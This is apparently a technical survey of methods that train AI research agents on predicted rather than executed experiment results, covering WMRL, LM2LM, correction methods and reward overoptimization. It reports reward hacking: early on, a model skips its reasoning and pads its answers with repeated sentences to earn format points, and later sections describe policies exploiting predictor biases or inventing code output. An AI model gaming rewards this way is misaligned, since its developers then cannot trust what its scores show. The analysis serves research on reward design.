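With reinforcement learning alone, the model stopped writing reasoning partway through training but still received the points for format. After a penalty was added for responses shorter than 600 characters, the model filled the space by repeating three or four sentences. Its accuracy was 72.7%, so training had raised the part of the reward that depended on the right answer. The model had gamed the requirement to reason, because the reward checked only the layout of the reasoning.

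The remedy was to fine-tune the model on 170 example explanations taken from papers before reinforcement learning. The model then produced coherent reasoning and reached 71.4% accuracy. The two accuracies are nearly the same, so the reasoning did not improve the predictions, and a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the model chose an idea for a sensible reason. With another version of the algorithm, the explanations shrank during training to remarks like one idea being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

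### Predicting how much a change will help

A pair shows only which idea is better. Wang and colleagues asked for the size of the gain and then measured how well the predictions ordered the experiments, using Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose a predictor estimates the gains from five changes:

| Change | Measured gain | Measured rank | Predicted gain | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 1 | 0.040 | 2 |
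| B | 0.015 | 2 | 0.060 | 1 |
| C | 0.006 | 3 | 0.030 | 3 |
| D | 0.001 | 4 | −0.020 | 5 |
| E | −0.010 | 5 | 0.010 | 4 |

With d as the difference between a change's two ranks and n as the number of changes,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Four changes are off by one rank, so the sum of d² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A perfect ordering gives 1, an unrelated one gives about 0 and a reversed one gives −1. The predicted gains in the table are mostly far too large, but this doesn't affect the correlation.

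Wang and colleagues' archive covers nine environments and took 171,862 hours on H100 GPUs to produce. Most of the environments concern training small language models from scratch, and the others concern later stages of training or the speed of a finished model. The predictor was Claude Opus 5, which they did not train for the task. They put past records into its prompt and asked about changes whose results it had not seen. They tested this in five environments:

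| Environment | Records in the prompt | Rank correlation without records | With records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Further training on mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Speeding up a finished model | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The average rose from 0.51 to 0.77. Even 34 records helped on the code task, where experiments averaged about 400 GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues also compared 13 language models in the first environment. The weakest model with records (0.64) slightly outperformed the strongest without them (0.62). More reasoning made little difference.

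Records from one environment can also help forecast results in another. For each of five environments in which small language models learn from scratch, Wang and colleagues supplied 244 records from the other four and none from the target. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, although the change was within the margin of error for two of the five. The five environments are closely related, so the result does not show that records about training a model would help predict the outcome of, for example, an interpretability study.

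Records of past experiments can mislead when those experiments started from a different setup. Muon is an algorithm for updating a network's weights. Changes involving it had mostly brought gains elsewhere in the archive, so a simple method that copies the results of the most similar past experiments predicted a gain of 0.018 from a Muon variant in the Nanochat environment. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without seeing any records, predicted that the model would get worse by 0.035, presumably because it could tell from the description that Nanochat already used Muon.

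### Choosing which experiments to run

A predictor with a high rank correlation may still miss the best experiment. In the five-change example, a researcher who ran only the top prediction would choose B and miss the extra 0.005 from A, a loss called regret. When Wang and colleagues had the predictor choose 3 experiments out of 16, records from the same environment reduced regret by an average of 58%, and records from other environments by 52%.

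The absolute amounts are small. For the first environment in the table, regret fell from 0.0028 to 0.0007. Retraining the unchanged model from different random seeds gave losses with a standard deviation of 0.0054. An improvement of 0.002 may add up over many choices, but in any one choice it is smaller than the typical variation between seeds.

They also simulated a longer search in that environment. In each of eight rounds, 16 new candidates arrived and the predictor chose three experiments, whose results were then added to its records. The best gain found was 15.8% higher when the predictor started with records from the same environment than when it started with none, and 11.6% higher when it started with records from other environments. The candidates came from a fixed pool of experiments that Wang and colleagues had already run, so the predictor's choices did not affect which candidates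 came later.

Scoring 16 candidates cost about $6.30, compared with roughly $127 for a typical experiment. At the same price per GPU-hour, the whole archive would have cost over $500,000, so a laboratory that has to build such an archive first may save little.

### Predicting the whole output or only the reward

A training run prints error messages, progress reports and finally a score. Researchers disagree about how much of this output a predictor should produce. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts all of it. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues for predicting only which program will score higher, and calls such a predictor a world reward model. Both papers study programs that AI agents write for machine-learning competitions.

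The case for predicting only the winner is that the predictor sees just a task description and two programs, so any output it imagines adds no evidence about which program will win. If the best possible reading of the code gives the first program a 70% chance of winning, imagining output can't make a choice between the two right more than 70% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove this for predictors of any size and for any amount of reasoning.

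They also show how learning to predict the output can do harm. In their example, program 1 succeeds 80% of the time and program 2 succeeds 30% of the time. Each run also prints ten yes-or-no lines that have nothing to do with success, and these are "yes" 10% of the time for program 1 and 90% for program 2. A very crude predictor, which can learn only one rate per program, fits all eleven lines together:

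program 1: (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 ≈ 0.16

program 2: (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 ≈ 0.85

It then chooses program 2 every time, because the irrelevant lines outnumber the one that matters. A more flexible predictor could learn separate rates and avoid the mistake. The example proves only that this mistake is possible, though real logs do contain far more progress reports than scores.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 18,438 pairs of programs in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*. The best untrained model they reported chose the better program in 61.5% of pairs, with the help of a report on the data. Lee and colleagues then trained ForeCritic, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 5,000 of the pairs, and it chose correctly in 79.4% of 12,438 others. It was at least 90% sure of its choice in 38% of those pairs, and was right in 95% of them. Because the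 general-purpose models in this comparison had no training on such results, the experiment shows that learning from real runs helps a great deal. It does not test whether a model trained to predict the output would have done worse.

In MLE-World, Ko and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 logged programs, about 59% of which had crashed or run out of time. The model's predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best model without this training. It predicted all syntax errors, which are visible in the code, and did worst on programs that ran out of time.

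The predicted output helped agents that used it to revise their programs. Starting from the same 150 unfinished solutions, an agent that combined four candidate programs into a new one reached an average leaderboard percentile of 20.6 with the predicted output and 14.0 without it. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the best possible choice between fixed programs, because the agent was writing a new program instead of choosing between existing ones. Even a model that only chooses may be unable to extract all the information in the code without help.

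Lee and colleagues' argument is more relevant to a training reward, because the algorithm needs only a number. But the chance of winning may be the wrong number. In another of their examples, one program always scores 0.60, and another scores 0.61 51% of the time and zero otherwise. The second wins more often, but its average score is only 0.31. Rewarding the chance of winning would train a policy to write programs like the second. Rewarding the predicted average score would avoid this, but it would bring back the preference for safe ideas that Si and colleagues found when they ran every experiment.

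Predictions can be more accurate when the predictor gathers experimental evidence first. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) let a predictor run small pilot experiments before choosing between two programs. Without pilots, the three language models they tested were right on 65% to 67% of past pairs. Five minutes of pilot experiments raised accuracy to 78.5%, and four hours raised it to 84.0%. Most of the improvement came from the first five minutes, often from shortened versions of the full training run.

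### Accuracy on proposals that a policy has yet to make

All four trained predictors did worse on a test further from their training data. The rows use different measures, so only the drop within each row is meaningful.

| Predictor | Similar to the training data | Further from it |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 77.0% | 63.6% (unpublished ideas) |
| Mule and colleagues | 77.1% | 45.7% (other fields) |
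| Lee and colleagues | 79.4% | 71.5% (neither program seen in training) |
| Ko and colleagues | 77.9% | 53.3% (three new tasks) |

Training moves a policy away from the old data and towards proposals that the predictor rates highly. Suppose the policy makes 100 proposals that would all bring no gain, and the predictor's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 100 predictions will be about 0.025 on average. Repeating an experiment averages out its noise, but rerunning the predictor mostly gives the same error, because the error comes from how it evaluates that proposal. Errors that average out across an archive therefore bias the predictions upwards once a policy can search for highly rated proposals.

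Wen and colleagues found one such weakness when they tested their system for 289 possible biases. It passed most of the tests, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make it favour them. But it was right 81% of the time when the better idea had more specialised and detailed mechanisms, and only 62% of the time when it did not. This preference does little harm among published ideas, where specialised methods may often be better, but a policy rewarded by this predictor could learn to add specialised detail to every proposal, whether or not it helped.

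Successful research also makes the records out of date, and this happens sooner as the policy improves. Wang and colleagues measured every gain in an environment from the same starting point. Once a laboratory adopts the best change, the starting point moves, and other changes that solved the same problem may no longer help, much as the Muon variant did not help a model that already used Muon.

Foster and colleagues base their main claims on live searches rather than past pairs, because their archive came from earlier agents working on different kinds of task. Those agents had also spent more effort on programs that scored well early, which biased the labels. In the live searches, an agent wrote 15 candidates at a time and a predictor chose one to run. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, the average score was 0.684 without a predictor, 0.711 with a predictor that used no pilot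 experiments, and 0.729 with one that did. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the best would have given 0.748. A run with either predictor beat a run without one about 59% of the time, and the margins of error only just excluded 50%.

This is better evidence than accuracy on an archive, because the candidates were new. But the agent's underlying model never changed, so the test only involved choosing among 15 proposals that nobody had optimized for high predicted scores. Reinforcement learning would select much more strongly for proposals that the predictor overrates, over thousands of proposals. To find out whether the predictor's accuracy lasts, researchers have to keep running some of the policy's latest experiments, either a random sample or the ones the predictor rates highest.

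## Running one experiment in ten to correct a predicted reward

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) presents World Model RL (WMRL), a method that predicts the score of every attempt and executes a small share of the attempts throughout training to correct the predictions. The researchers used it to train two small models to write programs for machine-learning competitions. On average, the two models did at least as well as models trained by executing every attempt, and their training used about a third of the compute.

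### Why execution limits training

A language model can write many attempts at once on the same GPU, so each additional attempt adds little GPU time. But each resulting program must run in its own sandbox, an isolated environment where it loads the data and trains a model on a GPU that no other program is using. Twice as many attempts therefore take twice as much execution time.

Each training step in this study covers eight groups of eight attempts. In each attempt, the policy can write up to four versions of its program, revising it after seeing the output. One step can therefore involve up to 256 programs, each with up to 20 minutes on a GPU. That time limit is short for this kind of work, since Zheng and colleagues mention runs of up to nine hours on a similar benchmark.

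Training the smaller model with real execution took 883 GPU-hours. Replacing every execution with a prediction cut this by about 70%, to 269.

### One training step

The predictor is the same language model that the policy starts from, and it does not change during training. It reads the task description and the program, then makes eight separate checks. In seven, it looks for reasons the program might fail, such as a missing library or a wrong file name, and in the eighth it rates the quality of the solution. A failed check caps the score. The predictor also writes the error message a real run would produce, so the policy can revise its program without running it.

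A training step then goes as follows:

1. The policy makes its 64 attempts, and the predictor scores them all.
2. The system executes at least one whole group of eight and records each attempt's predicted and true scores.
3. A correction fitted to all the recorded pairs adjusts the predicted scores of the other groups.
4. The algorithm computes advantages within each group, using true scores for the executed group and corrected predictions for the rest.
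5. It combines the groups into one update, giving more weight to the executed group.

Yang and colleagues call the executed groups anchor groups and put their share at about 10%. These are the audited groups in this report's terms.

### What bias and noise do to training

They split the predictor's error into two parts:

predicted score = true score + bias + noise

Suppose a program's true score is 0.40, and the predictor gives it 0.55 on average over many runs. The bias for that program is +0.15. If one run gives 0.60, the remaining +0.05 of the error is noise.

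The main theorem limits how far the policy's average true score can remain below the best achievable average after T training steps:

remaining gap ≤ (1 − γμ/4)^T × Δ₀ + (32M²/μ) × B² + (4Lγ/μ) × V

Here Δ₀ is the gap at the start, γ is the step size, and B is the largest bias on any possible attempt. V is the variance of the update from one group. Noise increases V by at most 4M²σ²/n, where σ is the largest standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of attempts in a group. The constants L, μ and M describe how the average score and the policy respond to small changes in the policy's parameters.

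The first term shrinks with every step. More training does not shrink the noise term, but a smaller step size does. Neither affects the bias term. In the invented figures below, 1% of the starting gap disappears at each step.

| Training | Rest of starting gap | Bias term | Noise term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.370 |
| 100 steps | 0.110 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.180 |
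| 500 steps | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 steps of half the size | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.062 |

*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) derives the same pattern for gradient methods in general. An upper limit on the error alone does not prove that bias does lasting harm, but the paper also includes an example in which training stops where the true slope is still as steep as the limit allows.

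Experiments on language models largely agree. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on arithmetic problems and deliberately put errors into the reward. Accepting 20% of wrong answers at random, or rejecting 50% of right ones, slowed learning but hardly changed the final performance. Accepting every answer that contained the word "Certainly" made performance level off too low. When the word was "python", performance collapsed almost to zero, because the models began writing code with invented output instead of doing the arithmetic. Collapse could happen even when the reward accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because a rare error becomes common if the policy learns to trigger it. This is a good reason for the theorem to use the largest bias instead of the average.

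According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such studies, random errors also lower the final score when the training budget is fixed and a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. WMRL's training includes such a penalty.

The WMRL predictor's instructions make it more likely to accept broken programs. They tell it to accept a program unless it can point to a specific line that is certain to fail, because rejecting a working program is "WORSE than a missed error". This rule may be sensible for feedback, since a false error message would lead the policy to change code that works. But in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, accepting wrong answers was the kind of error that could stop or reverse learning.

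### Which assumptions are doubtful

The theorem assumes that the average score is smooth, meaning that its slope does not change abruptly as the policy changes. It also assumes a maximum length, M, for the gradient of any attempt's log-probability. The predictor's error is bounded automatically, because all scores lie between 0 and 1. The most doubtful assumption is *gradient domination*:

(slope of the average score)² ≥ 2μ × (gap to the best achievable score)

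Under this condition, the gradient is large whenever a policy is far from the best score, so the policy can't get stuck on a flat stretch. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that the condition often holds for simple policies in problems with finitely many states and actions, but that such guarantees are hard to extend to language models with pass-or-fail rewards. Even in a more tractable setting, *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) finds that the strength of the condition depends on the policy's current parameters, so there may be no single value of μ.

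*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) gives a more concrete reason for doubt. If a model's attempts at a task all score nearly the same, the expected gradient for that task is close to zero. Before training, the smaller WMRL model averaged only 0.2 out of 100 on image competitions, so most of its attempts presumably scored zero. A policy with such uniformly low scores on most tasks would be far below the best policy but have a gradient close to zero, which gradient domination rules out. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves only that group-relative training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best policy.

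Without gradient domination, bias can drive training away from the minimum instead of only leaving a fixed error. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example in which the loss has a slope of 1 everywhere far from its minimum. A bias of −2 makes the measured slope −1, so every step moves away from the minimum, whatever the step size.

The guarantee is weak even if all the assumptions hold. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the slope is at most M, so gradient domination at the start of training requires μ ≤ M²/(2Δ₀). The bias term is then at least 64 × B² × Δ₀. If B is 1/8, this equals the whole starting gap, and the theorem guarantees no improvement. A predictor that consistently gives 0.3 to a single program that would crash has a B larger than 1/8. The theorem is useful mainly for explaining why bias and noise need different remedies.

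### Correcting the scale of the predictions

The remedy for bias is a monotone map, a function that turns predicted scores into corrected ones and never gives a lower result for a higher prediction. Isotonic regression finds the monotone map with the smallest squared error on the audited pairs. It sorts the pairs by predicted score and, wherever the true scores fall instead of rising, replaces neighbouring values with their average until none fall. For example:

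| Predicted score | True score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The second and third true scores are in the wrong order, so both become 0.15. On these five pairs, the mean squared error falls from 0.117 to 0.001. If the last four programs belonged to one group, the best one's advantage would fall from 0.275 to about 0.19, and training would no longer favour the program predicted at 0.50 over the one predicted at 0.40.

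WMRL leaves the predictions unchanged until it has 200 audited pairs, which takes 25 steps at one group per step. It then refits the map after every 64 new pairs so the correction can follow changes in the policy's programs, but each new batch has less influence on the map as the record grows.

A second theorem covers training with both corrections. Its bound divides the bias term by 1 + T/T₀, up to constant and logarithmic factors, so the term halves by step T₀ and approaches zero as training continues. T₀ is smaller if the audited pairs cover every level of true score well. Good coverage may be hard to get at the top of the scale, because a weak policy rarely writes excellent programs.

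The theorem also requires the bias to depend only on the true score. Two programs with a true score of 0.30 must receive the same prediction on average, even if one is cluttered and the other looks professional. Language models probably do not meet this condition. For example, Wen and colleagues' predictor was much more accurate when the better idea was also the more specialised one.

The proof also does not match the method. The proof estimates the average prediction for each true score and inverts that relationship, whereas the map used in training estimates the average true score for each prediction. Suppose half of all programs have a true score of 0 and half have a true score of 1, and the predictor is right 75% of the time for each. The fitted map turns a predicted 1 into 0.75 and a predicted 0 into 0.25. A program with a true score of 1 then receives 0.625 on average, however many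 pairs are used to fit the map. This bias does little harm within a group, because better programs still score higher on average, but the theorem's guarantee that it disappears does not hold.

### Weighting the audited groups

*Inverse-variance weighting* reduces the noise. The best way to average two independent estimates of the same quantity is to weight each by one divided by its variance. If an update from a predicted group has twice the variance of one from an audited group, the audited group's update should get twice the weight.

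WMRL estimates this ratio from the residual, the mean squared difference between corrected and true scores on recent audited attempts, relative to how much true scores vary within a group:

weight of an audited group = 1 + current residual / residual after warm-up

A predicted group always has a weight of 1. The weight of an audited group is therefore 2 just after warm-up, and it rises if the predictor gets worse. With a residual of 0.04 after warm-up, and one audited group among eight, the weights would be:

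| Current residual | Weight of the audited group | Its share of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 18% |
| 0.04 | 2 | 22% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.12 or more | 4 (the maximum) | 36% |

Yang and colleagues describe this as a fallback. If nothing in a program reveals how it will score, the residual stays large, and training comes to depend on real runs. But they cap the weight at 4 so that a few audited groups cannot dominate when the residual briefly jumps. Predicted groups therefore keep almost two-thirds of the weight even when their scores are useless.

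The monotone map provides a stronger fallback. If predicted and true scores are unrelated, the fitted map becomes almost flat, every attempt in a predicted group gets nearly the same score, and the advantages nearly vanish. Unlike ordinary training, the system then learns mainly from the one audited group per step instead of all eight groups, because it does not execute more attempts when the predictor fails. Another option is to execute attempts when the predictor's confidence is low, as Ko and colleagues do.

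Counting the audited group double should reduce noise only slightly. If an audited group has a variance of 1 and each of the seven predicted groups has a variance of 2, averaging all eight equally gives a variance of 0.234, and the best weighting, which counts the audited group double, gives 0.222. Any larger benefit probably comes from giving less influence to biased scores.

### Results on new competitions

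Yang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on 45 past Kaggle competitions from the MLE-Dojo collection. A third of these used tables, a third text and a third images. They tested the models on 14 other MLE-Dojo competitions, all with larger datasets than the training tasks of the same kind, and on 60 tasks from another benchmark, DSBench. A score is the percentage of entries on the real competition's leaderboard that the program would have beaten.

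| Model and training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | – | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| 4B, all real runs | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| 4B, predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 |
| 4B, WMRL | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 |
| 9B, untrained | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| 9B, all real runs | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| 9B, predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| 9B, WMRL | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

The savings in compute were 3.1-fold and 3.4-fold. *DSWorld*, a similar predictor for data-science agents, reports a 14-fold speed-up in training, but such figures depend on how long the replaced runs take. The 9B model trained with WMRL also slightly outscored an untrained open model with 120 billion parameters, which reached 20.5 and 31.7.

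Predictions alone produced 56% to 71% of the improvement that real runs gave. Adding the audited groups took fewer than 20 GPU-hours in each case. This is surprisingly little for a tenth of the groups, possibly because the system runs only the final program of each audited attempt, while ordinary training runs every version.

WMRL beat training on real runs in 12 of 14 comparisons by type of task. The theory gives no reason to expect this, because executing all eight groups would produce less noise and no bias. The scores average eight attempts by each trained model, which does not account for luck in the training run, so some of the one-to-three-point lead may be chance. It is safer to conclude that WMRL matched full execution while running far fewer experiments.

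Yang and colleagues also tested the corrections separately, using the same mixture of real and predicted scores each time.

| Correction | 4B, MLE-Dojo | 4B, DSBench | 9B, MLE-Dojo | 9B, DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Weighting only | 14.9 | 26.2 | 18.0 | 31.2 |
| Monotone map only | 15.7 | 28.1 | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| Both | 16.4 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Without a correction, the mixture did worse than real runs in every column. The map helped more than the weighting, which fits the theorem's emphasis on bias. The map cannot reverse the order of attempts in a group, so it must have helped by changing the sizes of the differences between them. For instance, it can shrink differences in a range where the predictions contain little information.

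In a further test with a simulated robot arm, the success rate was 37.4% before reinforcement learning, 38.3% after training on real outcomes, 39.2% with predicted rewards, and 41.2% with both plus the corrections. The predictor rated images of what the robot had actually done, so the result supports combining the two rewards but is not evidence that predictions can replace runs.

### When the predictor ranks two attempts wrongly

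Suppose the map from the earlier example corrects two new predictions, one from 0.50 to 0.15 and the other from 0.70 to 0.30. If the first program would really score 0.30 and the second 0.10, training reinforces the worse program. A monotone map can't reverse the order of two predictions, so at best it could have made the corrected scores equal.

This may happen often. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B, the model behind WMRL's larger predictor, picked the better of two programs only about 53% of the time when prompted, with or without reasoning. WMRL's eight checks might do better. Small models also write many programs that crash, and recognising those may be easier than picking the better of two working programs. But prompted models vary a lot at predicting errors. In Ko and colleagues' tests, one model correctly predicted which type of error, if any, a program would produce for 57%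 of programs, and another for only 28%. Always giving the most common result for the task was right 34% of the time.

In one WMRL run, the squared error of the corrected scores after warm-up was about as large as the normal variation within a group. Some of that error may have affected all attempts at a task equally and so cancelled out, but the predictor was not very precise.

Training can still make progress with weak predictions because it averages over many comparisons. At 53% accuracy, a hundred comparisons push the policy in the right direction 53 times and the wrong one 47 times. If the errors are not systematic, the small surplus of correct pushes adds up. Weak predictions do more harm in a search, where one wrong choice can discard a good program. When Lee and colleagues used a selector with 56% accuracy in three search agents, the average scores of all three fell.

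Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the policy discovers a trick that raises a program's corrected score by 0.10 but lowers its true score by 0.10. With seven predicted groups and an audited group of weight 2, the net effect is

(7 × 0.10 − 2 × 0.10) / 9 ≈ +0.056

and training reinforces the trick. Even at the maximum weight of 4, the effect is still +0.027. As the trick spreads, the audited pairs will include more programs with high predictions and low true scores, and the map will flatten. At the maximum weight, the audited group prevails once the predicted gain drops below about 0.057. The flatter map also reduces the reward for good programs with the same predictions, however. WMRL's test scores came from real runs and rose, so a trick this harmful probably did not take over.

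Fixing the ranking would require changing the predictor. WMRL reduces each executed program to a pair of numbers and never trains the predictor on the program itself. Lee and colleagues trained ForeCritic, a predictor of the same size, on the programs themselves, which took only 33 GPU-hours and raised its accuracy by about 25 points. They used it to guide searches and did not test its accuracy under reinforcement learning.

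### When the true score is expensive or disputed

A competition has an agreed measure and a hidden set of answers, so WMRL can treat the leaderboard score as the truth. Even in this field, the choice of measure matters. Lee and colleagues cite a finding that the program with the higher validation score also scored higher on the test data in only 72.2% of pairs.

The audits also took little compute. At 20 minutes or less each, the first 200 take at most 67 GPU-hours. If each were a 40-hour expert audit like the one in the robustness example, the first correction would require 8,000 hours of auditing, about four years of one person's working time. Each further step would need another 320 hours.

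The corrections only bring predictions closer to the audits, so any errors the auditors share pass into the reward. The weighting also assumes that audited scores are free of error, which is false when auditors disagree. If the policy moves towards work on which experts disagree more, the residual rises even if the predictor is no worse. WMRL then gives the audits more weight even though they have become less reliable.

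## Running the experiments that the predictor rates highest

Training a language model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. A fairly short reinforcement learning run, with 100 updates, 32 problems per update and 8 proposals per problem, produces 25,600 proposals. Scoring every proposal with a training run of that size would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

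*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this estimate and presents LM2LM, a method that needed only 200 real runs. The estimate assumes one of the paper's more expensive experiments. The paper's real runs averaged about 14 GPU-hours, and 25,600 runs of that length would cost about $5 million. Running one group in ten, as WMRL does, would still cost half a million dollars. LM2LM runs far fewer experiments, choosing the proposals that the predictor rates highest.

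### A predictor that reads new results

Each task in the study specifies a family of language models, a size, an amount of training text and a standard training recipe. The policy is Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It reads the task and the results of up to eight earlier experiments, then proposes changes to the recipe, such as a different learning-rate schedule. A coding agent turns the proposal into a runnable program. The gain is how much the new recipe lowers the validation loss.

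The predictor is OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with records of past experiments in its prompt, an arrangement that Wang and colleagues had tested. It starts with 100 records and estimates the gain from each proposal. The main part of the reward is

reward = predicted gain / typical variation on the task, limited to between −6 and +6

If the typical variation on a task is 0.004, a predicted gain of 0.010 scores 2.5. The limit prevents a few extreme predictions from dominating the update. A proposal that the coding agent cannot implement gets −6, and a repeat of an earlier experiment ranks below every valid proposal in its group. Types of change that are rare within a group get a small bonus, which discourages the kind of narrowing that Si and colleagues saw.

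Training pauses after steps 16, 40 and 64. At each pause, Lin and colleagues run the policy's highest-rated untested proposals once each, spreading them over different tasks, and add the measured gains to the predictor's records. The three rounds covered 31, 38 and 31 proposals, which brought the total to 200 runs, including the original 100. By step 96 the predictor had scored about 25,000 proposals, of which roughly one in 250 had actually been run.

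WMRL also corrects a language model's predictions with real results, but it only applies a monotone map to the scores, which can't reverse the order of two proposals. Adding a new record to the prompt can reverse the order, because the record includes which change failed and on which model. This correction doesn't require training the predictor further.

### Results on new tasks

The test used ten tasks that differed from the 40 training tasks in model size or amount of text. Lin and colleagues turned these into 78 test cases, each with its own history of real experiments, and ran four proposals per case. Sixty cases concern autoregressive models, which write one token after another. The other 18 concern diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. The table gives gains in thousandths of a bit per byte for autoregressive models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models. Both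 units measure how badly a model predicts text.

| Proposer | Autoregressive, average | Autoregressive, best of four | Diffusion, average | Diffusion, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | −7.94 | 11.39 | −4.18 | 5.89 |
| Untrained policy, 300 records in the prompt | 4.04 | 16.54 | 4.03 | 8.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 8.79 | 1.98 | 4.43 |
| GPT-6 Sol, 300 records in the prompt | 6.15 | 11.27 | 4.94 | 5.93 |
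| Policy fine-tuned on 300 records | −12.19 | 5.51 | −3.09 | 3.73 |
| Policy fine-tuned on the 114 successes | −22.95 | 9.69 | −3.72 | 3.37 |
| LM2LM | 17.06 | 23.40 | 7.10 | 9.93 |

LM2LM had the highest average and the highest best-of-four in both groups. The best-of-four result is encouraging because the policy that Si and colleagues trained on real runs improved its average idea but not its best ones. However, the best of four proposals is much easier to raise than the best of 128, and the untrained policy here made so many harmful proposals that it had a lot of room to improve.

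LM2LM's average gain on the autoregressive cases depends heavily on the Qwen3 model family. Twelve of the 60 cases use Qwen3 models, and LM2LM's average gain on them was 67.58, which accounts for about 79% of its total gain. Without Qwen3, its average is 4.42, compared with 3.09 for the best alternative. GPT-6 Sol with 300 records did better than LM2LM in nearly half of the autoregressive cases, including all 17 that use NanoChat. The 60 cases also come from only seven tasks, so they are far from independent.

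When Lin and colleagues removed every Qwen3 record and retrained the policy, it still gained 53.72 on the Qwen3 cases, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with records from the other families. This is good evidence that the policy can apply what it has learned to another family. But the Qwen3 tasks use the same training text and evaluation as OLMo-3, another family in the study, and the same change of optimizer helps in nearly all cases in both. In the main experiment, the policy learned to use that optimizer in 78% of its OLMo-3 proposals and in none of its NanoChat proposals, where the change does a lot of harm.

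Collecting the data cost $40,100, a third less than the $60,000 cost of the 300 records used in the other models' prompts. Nearly all of the $40,100 paid for real runs. The predictions cost about $860, or three to four cents per proposal. Reinforcement learning added $16,100, bringing the total to $56,100, so the overall saving was small. These figures exclude the cost of generating the proposals and writing the code.

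### Fine-tuning on the records directly

A simpler use of the same data is to train the policy to imitate past proposals. Lin and colleagues tried this with all 300 records and again with only the 114 whose proposals had brought a gain. On the autoregressive tasks, both trained policies did worse than the untrained one.

The first failure is easy to understand, because most of the 300 proposals had not helped. The second is more surprising, and over 60% of the shortfall came from NanoChat, where the policy trained only on successes lost 50.55 on average. A likely reason is that a change's success on one task does not show which other tasks it fails on, and the filter had removed the failures that would have shown this.

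Putting the records in the untrained policy's prompt raised its average from −7.94 to 4.04, so they did contain useful information. Lin and colleagues conclude that a few hundred proposals are too few to learn from by imitation. They report only one set of fine-tuning settings, so other settings might have done less damage. Reinforcement learning instead used a third of the records to inform a predictor, which could then compare eight new proposals for the same case and repeat such comparisons thousands of times.

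### The overoptimization curve

A predictor with fixed records can't supply such comparisons indefinitely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the benefit runs out in ordinary chatbot training, where developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and then train the policy to raise the reward model's score. Measuring true quality would have taken a great many human judgements, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained much smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and recorded the scores from both the proxies and the gold model.

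They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model, which is zero when the two give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how much early training helps, and β sets how quickly the benefit fades. Both depend on the proxy. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve looks like this:

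| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 900 | −0.6 |

The true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then falls, in this example to below that of the untrained model. The proxy's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only the proxy cannot tell when the true reward has peaked.

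Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the real share of any gain in the proxy is

real share = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

With equal variances, true quality rises half as much as the proxy score, so it never declines as the score goes up. Gao and colleagues think that when true quality does decline, it is mostly because training moves the policy towards answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the original data, and a proxy that has learned this will keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers.

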